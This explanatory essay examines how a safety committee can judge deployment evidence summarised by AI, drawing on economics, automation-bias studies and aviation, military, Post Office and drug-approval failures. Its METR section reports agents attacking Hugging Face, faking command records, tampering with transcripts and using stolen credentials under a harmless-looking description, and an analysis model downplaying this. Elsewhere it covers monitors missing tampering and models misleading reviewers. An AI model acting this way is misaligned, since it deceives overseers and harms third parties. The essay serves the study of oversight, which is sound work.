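Evidence is usually summarised several times before it reaches the committee. Help Net Security notes that when an agent finishes a piece of code, it attaches its own account of what it did and why, so the first summary may come from the system under review. Another system condenses many such accounts into findings, and a third turns the findings into a report. The members may then ask for a shorter version. The real document that most resembles the committee's 40 pages is Anthropic's August risk report,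 which has 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

Suppose three findings speak against deployment, the report passes through three summaries, and each summary keeps any given finding with probability $p$. A finding reaches the committee only if it survives all three, which has probability $p^3$. The chance that at least one of the findings arrives is

$$1-(1-p^3)^3$$

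| Chance that each summary keeps a finding | A given finding arrives | At least one of three arrives | All three arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 80% | 51% | 88% | 13% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 33% | 0.2% |

If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a given finding, the committee will probably hear at least one of the three bad findings about the model (0.88), but it will seldom hear all three. That matters if each finding looks tolerable alone and only the three together would justify a refusal. At 50%, the chance that any of them reaches the committee is 0.33, so about two times in three the members will read a report with no bad news, even though every summary was an honest attempt to shorten a longer text.

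The formula assumes that whether one finding survives doesn't affect whether the others do, and that surviving one summary doesn't make a finding more likely to survive the next. Neither assumption is very realistic. If the summarising systems keep or drop all three findings together, perhaps because all three concern log files, then at 80% the chance that anything arrives falls from 88% to 51%. But a finding prominent enough to survive the first summary may well survive the rest. If the first summary alone determines whether each finding survives, and does so separately for each one, the chance rises to more than 99%. The company can't tell from the final report which case applies.

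Summarising summaries began as a method for helping people judge AI output. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train models on tasks that take people too long to evaluate. They had a model summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, and repeat this until it had summarised the whole book. OpenAI reported that people who had read the book gave 5% of the results a score of 6 out of 7, about the average for summaries written by people, and gave 15% a 5. The model was a version of GPT-3, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. The committee may also have no judge who has read all the evidence, as the judges here had read the book.

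A company can reduce the losses without making the report longer. Each later summary can draw on the original records as well as on the summary below it, so that a finding omitted early can still be included later. The company can also keep every level of summary and link them together. Zhang and Verou's *Wikum* presents a tool of this kind for long online discussions, which gives readers a tree of summaries with the detail underneath. A member who was already worried about log files could open that branch and find a warning missing from the top summary, but a member without that worry might not know to look there.

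### What tends to disappear

The example treated all findings alike, but some kinds of content are easier to lose than others. Here is how four kinds might fare in the committee's report, in invented wording:

| | In the working notes | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The monitor flagged 3 of 4,000 runs. We don't know how many it missed. | Tampering is rare (under 0.1% of runs). |
| Dissent | Two engineers think the test environments are too easy to recognise. | The team considers the environments realistic. |
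| Tests not run | We had no time to try the model with access to live log files. | (nothing) |
| Verification | An agent reports this. Nobody has looked at the runs. | Analysis of the runs confirms this. |

Of the losses, the loss of uncertainty is the best measured. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. It counted a summary as overgeneralised if the summary made a broader claim than the original, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries of the same kind written by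 people. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Companies have since replaced all of those models, and summarising a medical paper isn't the same as summarising safety tests, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to the committee's report. The direction of the error is still relevant, because "under 0.1% of runs" is the same kind of mistake. It presents what one monitor found in one set of tests as a fact about the model.

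Tests that were never run are hard to summarise because they have no results to condense, and a summary can easily make their absence look like a good result. If the testers never gave the model access to live log files, a report can truthfully state that no test found the model tampering with them.

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed part of Anthropic's August report before publication, found no claim that it thought the authors knew was false. According to Clubic, it nevertheless judged one passage more reassuring than the facts as a whole supported. The passage could have passed a line-by-line fact-check, but it relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out that had failed several times for a body of alignment research.

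Dissent can also be lost, because a summary usually gives the position a team reached, and the objections the team rejected seem the obvious thing to cut. An approver can protect dissent with fairly little effort by having the objectors write their own page, which no one else may edit.

### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of people dealing with an AI record too large to read. It covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

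METR gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed layers of further agents. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the researchers to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. This left the researchers with a second record that was too long to read properly. METR admits that it had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

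The researchers caught some of the agents' mistakes, in some cases only after a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described differences between two datasets that didn't exist. A search for transcripts in which agents had faked the record of their own commands found 96, but it missed the agent that had started the message board. The estimated share of agents that had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts was about 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. A committee that received only one of those figures would not know about the other.

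METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

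They checked parts of the work without reading everything. To see whether their transcripts covered the incident, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also went back for more data. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would favour the agents that took part in it. On a later visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the board, and they revised their findings substantially.

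This was an account by users rather than a controlled test, and better instructions improved the agents' work somewhat. It is still some of the best evidence on how a recent model summarises safety evidence in practice. The researchers thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Both judgements seem right. The committee is in a similar position, except that its members are unlikely to spend six days on the records.

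METR marked the limits of its evidence, and the committee could easily do the same. Where OpenAI allowed only a paraphrase of an agent's reasoning, METR put the paraphrase in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. It also warned readers that it had been unable to verify some of the anecdotes its agents had compiled. The 40 pages could have similar marks showing, for each claim, whether a person read the underlying records, checked a sample of them, or took an agent's word for it. If the marks showed that nearly every claim on page 23 relied on an agent's word, the members would at least know what to ask for before they voted.

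## How people decide when a more competent system recommends

Even if the company marks every claim in the 40 pages to show who has checked it, the five members still have to vote on a deployment recommended by a system that has read far more of the evidence than they have. Company boards were in this position with their managers long before AI, and economists have modeled it. The model implies that people who know little about a proposal often do best to accept it. Experiments suggest that people also accept advice when they believe they made up their own minds.

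### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

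In the model, an approver and an adviser choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The approver can always overrule the adviser, and her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

- $B$ is her gain from the project that is best for her.
- $E$ is the chance that she learns enough to identify that project herself.
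- $e$ is the chance that the adviser learns enough to identify the project he likes best.
- $\alpha$, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of $B$ she can expect from the adviser's favourite. It measures how well his aims match hers.
- $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her, in time and effort, to be informed with probability $E$.

If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the adviser is informed, she accepts his proposal, because it is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

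Suppose she is informed 5% of the time and the adviser 95%. She makes her own choice in 5% of cases and approves his recommendation in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. In the remaining 5% nothing happens. She has formal authority over every case but real authority over only one in twenty. She may be quite happy with this, because if $\alpha$ is 0.9, she gets about 86% of $B$ before costs, compared with 5% if she ignored the adviser.

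The number of proposals matters because the decision-maker's time is limited. Suppose a committee can properly study five proposals a year, and its adviser is informed about 95% of them.

| Proposals a year | Chance that the committee is informed about a given one | Decisions of its own | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | about 5 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | about 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | about 945 |

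The committee works equally hard in each row. AI agents can increase the number of proposals much faster than a company can add qualified committee members. Pistillo and colleagues expect this volume to force reviewers to either rubber-stamp AI work or hand more of the review to other AI agents.

A better adviser also gives the approver less reason to study. In the model, raising her chance of being informed is worth $(1-\alpha e)B$ to her per unit of probability. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, this is 0.55$B$ if the adviser is informed half the time, but only about 0.15$B$ if he is informed 95% of the time. But she has to guess $\alpha$. If she guesses 0.9 and the true value is 0.5, further study with the better adviser is worth about 0.53$B$, more than three times what she thinks. So she will study far too little if the adviser's aims differ from hers in a way she hasn't noticed.

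The adviser may prefer that the decision-maker not learn more. According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate gains from a better-informed superior only if $\beta > e$, where $\beta$ is the share of his own best outcome that he can expect when she chooses and $e$ is the probability that he is informed himself. An adviser who is informed 95% of the time would therefore want her to know more only if he could expect more than 95% of his best outcome from her choice. It is unclear whether current AI systems have aims in this sense, but the engineers who want their model deployed do, and they help decide what the committee sees.

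In the model, it is rational for the approver to ratify without understanding, partly because the adviser's favourite project is never worse for her than doing nothing. A safety committee can't assume that. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would do harm. An uninformed approver can still use her formal authority by refusing everything until the adviser gives her evidence she can verify that rules out the harmful project. She doesn't need to know which of the other projects is best. The five members could do the same by naming the outcomes they fear most and voting no until someone shows them evidence against each.

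They would also need to start early. Aghion and Tirole point out that directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI, argues that a system can also gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. If the 40 pages compare only full deployment and no deployment, the members may never discuss a three-week trial with one team.

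The model's main argument against close supervision is weaker for AI. Human subordinates who expect their superiors to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so a superior may gain by interfering less. An AI agent presumably doesn't work less hard because a committee rejected its last proposal. A company can therefore question its agents' work more aggressively than that of a human research division.

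### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory service at a fictional farm cooperative raised productivity, and had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

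The analysis involved four choices with two defensible answers each, such as how to measure productivity and whether to estimate the effect for all farms or only enrolled ones. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which answer the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for the assigned answer without distorting the data.

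The trial compared people whose agents leaned in opposite directions, so an agent with no influence would have agreed with its user about 50% of the time. On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with their agent 86% of the time, the rate expected if they had followed it on 72% of the choices and ignored it on the rest. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each choice, from 81% for the choice of which farms to cover to 92% for the choice of productivity measure.

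Already having an opinion did little to protect people from the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent argued against the side they had already taken, compared with 6% when it agreed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect.

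The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's coin-flipped leanings alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Much of the influence may therefore have come through the earlier choices, which determined the estimate that each analyst compared with the board's threshold. In the same way, a committee member could reject the report's recommendation, work from the figures instead, and still reach the conclusion that the agents' definition of tampering led her to.

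Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices correctly. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained those choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So the company can't find out who decided by asking the members for their reasons, which may also have come from the agent.

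Because both answers to each question were defensible, the 86% is not an error rate, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an analyst who followed the agent was persuaded or just went along. They had also made the agent's leanings stronger than usual to measure their effect. The task was fictional and typically took about an hour, so a committee with real responsibility and several days might resist more. But a safety assessment is full of choices between defensible answers, and the trial suggests that people tend to leave these to the agent.

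Anthropic's agents were also useful. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who used one made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one. Mediafax notes that those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the AI.

Advice from AI doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. This may be because people know how much they want to give to charity. Few people have firm views on how to weight farm data, so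 if that explanation is right, committee members would be most open to influence on technical questions, where they also most need advice.

### When the advice is wrong

Measuring automation bias requires questions with correct answers, which medical images provide. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions actually came from the researchers, who made 12 of the 40 wrong, so the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2023. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did no better with right suggestions (82%) but did better with wrong ones (46%).

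Experience gave some protection in that trial, but it doesn't always. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers with and without computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. The software's misses presumably affected them most because a miss can only mislead a reader who would otherwise have found the cancer.

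Expertise may protect people from a system's errors without making their decisions independent of it. Anthropic's economic research on how people use Claude Code finds that experts in the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from the agent's mistakes. This is compatible with the farm trial. An expert can object when she notices that an agent has used the wrong data, but if the agent has made a reasonable choice that she wouldn't have made, nothing looks wrong to her. The five members could therefore be good at catching blunders and still leave most of the judgement to the system.

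### Whether explanations help

Companies often respond to such findings by having the system explain its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

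*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), a study of 457 hospital clinicians, came to a similar conclusion. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia too readily in very old patients. Explanatory images highlighted the parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, which should have made some of the biases easy to see.

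| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about two of the eleven lost points, a difference small enough to be chance.

Explanations can improve judgement if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation let them verify the AI's route quickly. The explanation didn't help when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze. Larger rewards for correct answers also made people more careful.

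A paragraph explaining why 3 cases of tampering in 4,000 runs is tolerable would probably make the members more willing to approve, but they could not check it quickly. Links to the three records and to the ten cases the monitor came closest to flagging would give them evidence they could examine in an hour.

Explanations are also harder to rely on if training has made a model's wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured this effect by giving people a few minutes per question to judge answers from models trained on human approval. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models were small and are now obsolete, and companies may have become better at preventing this.

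People often catch errors in a document by checking it against other sources. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a case in which someone filed AI-generated court transcripts under a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies by comparing the filed transcripts with an independent one, then contacted the transcriber, who had never certified them. They could not have learned this by reading the false transcripts more carefully.

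### Reading the agent's account first

People judge a piece of work differently if they see someone else's conclusion first. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

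The Oxford and SaferAI researchers who warned about trimmed monitoring rules see the same danger in code review, according to Help Net Security. A reviewer who first reads the agent's own account of its code tends to accept the stated intention and then read the code as an attempt to carry it out. The researchers expect this to affect good reviewers too. They also describe a slower effect, in which agent-written code, tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers treat them as the standard for what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it becomes part of that standard.

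The researchers applied three methods of safety analysis, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, to an imaginary company pieced together from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They didn't observe any reviewers, so the analysis shows how review could fail but not how often it does. The evidence from estate agents makes the mechanism plausible, and a company could test it at little expense by giving half its reviewers the code first and comparing how many known bugs each half finds. The committee could also change its own reading order by looking at ten raw records before opening the report.

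A reviewer also needs to understand the work to disagree with an agent, and using AI can weaken that understanding. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers, mostly junior, had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The study concluded that AI use impairs "conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" and brings no significant gain in speed on average. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did considerably better than those who let it write the code.

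This was a short test of beginners with a new tool, so it can't show that experienced staff forget what they already know. But some of the junior engineers of 2026 will probably sit on committees in 2036. If they learn their trade mainly by accepting agents' work, those committees may have no one who could have disputed the number on page 23.

Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Asking each member to defend her vote afterwards may therefore help, although a member who can't verify the evidence will have little to check, however responsible she feels.

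### When deferring is right

In many company decisions, people who overrule a better judge make things worse, although most of this evidence treats deference as a problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a test to score job applicants. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and the more often they did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. These managers may have believed they had useful information that the test didn't capture, but on average they were wrong.

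*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on people alone when they were the better judges, but adding a person tended to lower the AI's accuracy when the AI was better. The experiments predate current models, which beat people at more tasks, so there are probably more decisions now that adding a person would make worse.

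An approver would do best to overrule the system only where it is likely to be wrong, but the system's stated confidence may not show her where that is. Kirgis and colleagues report that current frontier models succeed more often than they used to but remain poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures. In their experiment, the agents' internal reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. A committee that looks closely only where the system's stated confidence is low will therefore miss some of its worst mistakes.

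### Rare and severe errors

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. That is reasonable for hiring, where one bad choice does about as much harm as another, but it can mislead when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest.

Suppose an AI adviser judges 990 of 1,000 proposals correctly and a committee working alone judges only 900 correctly. Five of the 1,000 would lead to disaster. The adviser approves all five, because they involve a kind of harm that its training didn't cover, while the committee stops three of them. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a disaster costs $C$, the totals are

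$$\text{adviser: } 5+5C \qquad\qquad \text{committee: } 98+2C$$

The committee does better if a disaster is more than 31 times as bad as an ordinary mistake ($C > 31$). If $C$ is 1,000, following the adviser does as much harm as 5,005 ordinary mistakes, and following the committee does as much as 2,098, even though the committee is wrong ten times as often.

The adviser's track record would hardly reveal the problem. As with the contractors' conversations, the company would need about 3,000 cases without a bad one to be 95% confident that the rate of bad cases was below 1 in 1,000. At 50 decisions a year, that would take 60 years, and the adviser would have changed many times by then.

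The calculation favours the committee only because it assumes that people stop three of the five, and they might stop none. People are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A committee faces a similar problem when an unsound proposal arrives after 200 sound ones.

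The safety case for keeping a human vote therefore depends on whether the members catch errors the system misses, especially the worst ones. The committee can improve its chances of catching these by using its five thorough studies a year on the proposals that would be hardest to undo and following the system's advice on most of the others.

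## Four approvals that rested on evidence from others

Long before AI systems produced evidence, aviation regulators, defence officials and judges had to rely on evidence they couldn't reproduce. Official investigators have shown who knew what, and when, in three of their failures. The fourth case, drug approval in the United States, is more encouraging because the regulator can redo the applicant's analysis.

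### Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and many had FAA authority to approve parts of their employer's designs. An FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 in March 2019. Before both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines, mounted in a new position, changed how the aircraft handled. The program relied on a single sensor for the wing's angle to the airflow, and that sensor gave false readings on both flights.

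The first version of MCAS was fairly harmless. It acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of measurement to agree, and could move the stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the two measurements, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

An international panel of regulators investigated the certification. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the details had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. No document described MCAS as a complete system, and Boeing did not update the certification papers to reflect the changes. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know still had the earlier version of MCAS in mind when they agreed to leave it out of the flight manual. The panel thought that if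 the agency's engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess which certification work Boeing should do. An approver who delegates only the less risky work has to know which work is risky, and the FAA depended on Boeing for that knowledge.

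Boeing's engineers could have reconstructed the evidence, and some came close. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says that one engineer asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it did not share the test result with the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and records.

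The employees with FAA authority were supposed to connect Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure. So the officials who could refuse approval lacked the data held by these employees, who could not comfortably refuse.

After the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate in December 2018 that, without a fix, the design could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later. By then the agency had both the estimate and the authority to ground the aircraft, so lack of information explains the certification much better than it explains the second crash.

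Regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) presents the work of an independent team of specialists that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and limits what it may delegate before it has reviewed a new safety-critical feature itself. The FAA still delegates because it has far fewer engineers than Boeing.

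### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe, which had been there for decades. Somebody should have noticed the danger by 2005, because the Ministry of Defence had just spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on a safety case for the aircraft.

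The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of that safety case. A team at the ministry was responsible for accepting it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems presented its work to the ministry and QinetiQ at a meeting in the summer of 2004. It had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, often with only a vague note that more work was needed. Its representatives did not mention this, and the others came away believing that the job was essentially finished. The ministry's managers had left the project largely to a fairly junior official. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting and supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

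The ministry's dependence differed from the FAA's. Its staff didn't have to piece the system together from fragments, because the gaps were in the reports. An engineer with the drawings and an hour beside the aircraft could have seen fuel couplings close to an unprotected hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the accident. He wrote with hindsight, but his conclusion relied little on it because BAE Systems had itself listed the hazard.

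He thought people had been careless mainly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. The track record was real, but the aircraft had changed. Engineers had hurriedly added in-flight refuelling during the Falklands War of 1982, which created a new way for fuel to escape near the pipe. The assumption also made writing the safety case seem like paperwork, and an open hazard seem like an unfilled box on a form.

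The ministry retired the last of this type of Nimrod in March 2010. A month later it set up a separate Military Aviation Authority with power over the project teams. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists Haddon-Cave's principles for safety cases, which he preferred to call "risk cases". These include that they should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". "Home-grown" meant that the people who operate the equipment should write the case themselves as far as possible, so a company that has AI agents write its safety case goes against this principle.

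### Post Office Horizon

From 1999, the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to replace any missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting, which it could do without the police. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

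The jury in such a trial saw Horizon's figures and sometimes heard a Fujitsu employee vouch for them. It did not see Fujitsu's internal log of known errors or learn that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked the court several times before and during her trial for more of Horizon's records but did not get them. In November 2010, while she was pregnant, a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

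Fujitsu could have reconstructed the figures from the detailed transaction records it kept. The Post Office could have asked for those records in each case but often didn't. Outside experts could also do the work once they had access. In a civil case that about 550 claimants brought against the Post Office, computer experts went through the error logs and, within a year or two of seeing the files, identified a long list of bugs that could create false shortfalls. The convictions had rested on these ordinary software faults. The High Court accepted much of the experts' evidence in December 2019.

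A change in the law made it harder for defendants to get that far. Until 2000, English prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office replied that the requirement was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

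The presumption makes some sense for a speed camera or a till, since trials would be very slow if someone had to prove that every machine worked. But it works badly when one side holds all the records of the machine's faults. A defendant needed evidence of errors to challenge the presumption, and she needed the records to find that evidence, but the Post Office could refuse her access on the ground that she had no evidence of errors. The draft American Rule 707 would instead require the party offering the output to show that it is reliable.

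The Ministry of Justice has argued that the presumption did not cause the miscarriages of justice. In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, it blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and said that changing the rule would not prevent such conduct. The ministry is partly right, because the Post Office ignored its existing duty to disclose material that helped the defence. But if the prosecution had been required to prove that Horizon worked, somebody would have had to testify to that in detail, and missing records would have weakened the prosecution's case instead of the defendant's.

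Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption by April 2025. The presumption still stood in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Keen, for the opposition, telling ministers that they had had long enough to decide. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, another peer says he had the impression that the minister would rather deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run trials, than by statute. He adds that France and Germany already require proof that digital evidence is reliable, and that their courts still function.

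Other consequences came faster. The Post Office has brought no private prosecutions since 2015, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the government had paid victims more than £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

AI may soon create a new way for police to fail to disclose evidence. In July 2026 the government accepted proposals to let police use AI to review and summarise the material they gather, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Police need the help because an average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents. But a defendant will then depend on an AI system to identify material that might help her, and if it misses an error log, she may never learn that the log exists.

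### Drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the data on each patient in its main trials, in a standard electronic format, as well as its own analysis. The agency's statisticians rerun that analysis and try others. They can include patients whom the company left out, for example, or count side effects differently. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and compare the patients' records with what the company submitted.

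Researchers had reported that Anturane, a drug for gout, cut sudden deaths by about three-quarters among people who had recently had a heart attack. Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger of the FDA examined the case records and reported in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (1980) that the researchers had classified the causes of death inconsistently, mostly in ways that favoured the drug. The researchers had also excluded some patients after they had died. Once the reviewers corrected for these choices, the evidence for the effect on sudden death was no longer convincing, and the FDA refused to approve the drug for that use. The FDA could not have found these problems from the published results alone, because the figures already reflected the researchers' classifications.

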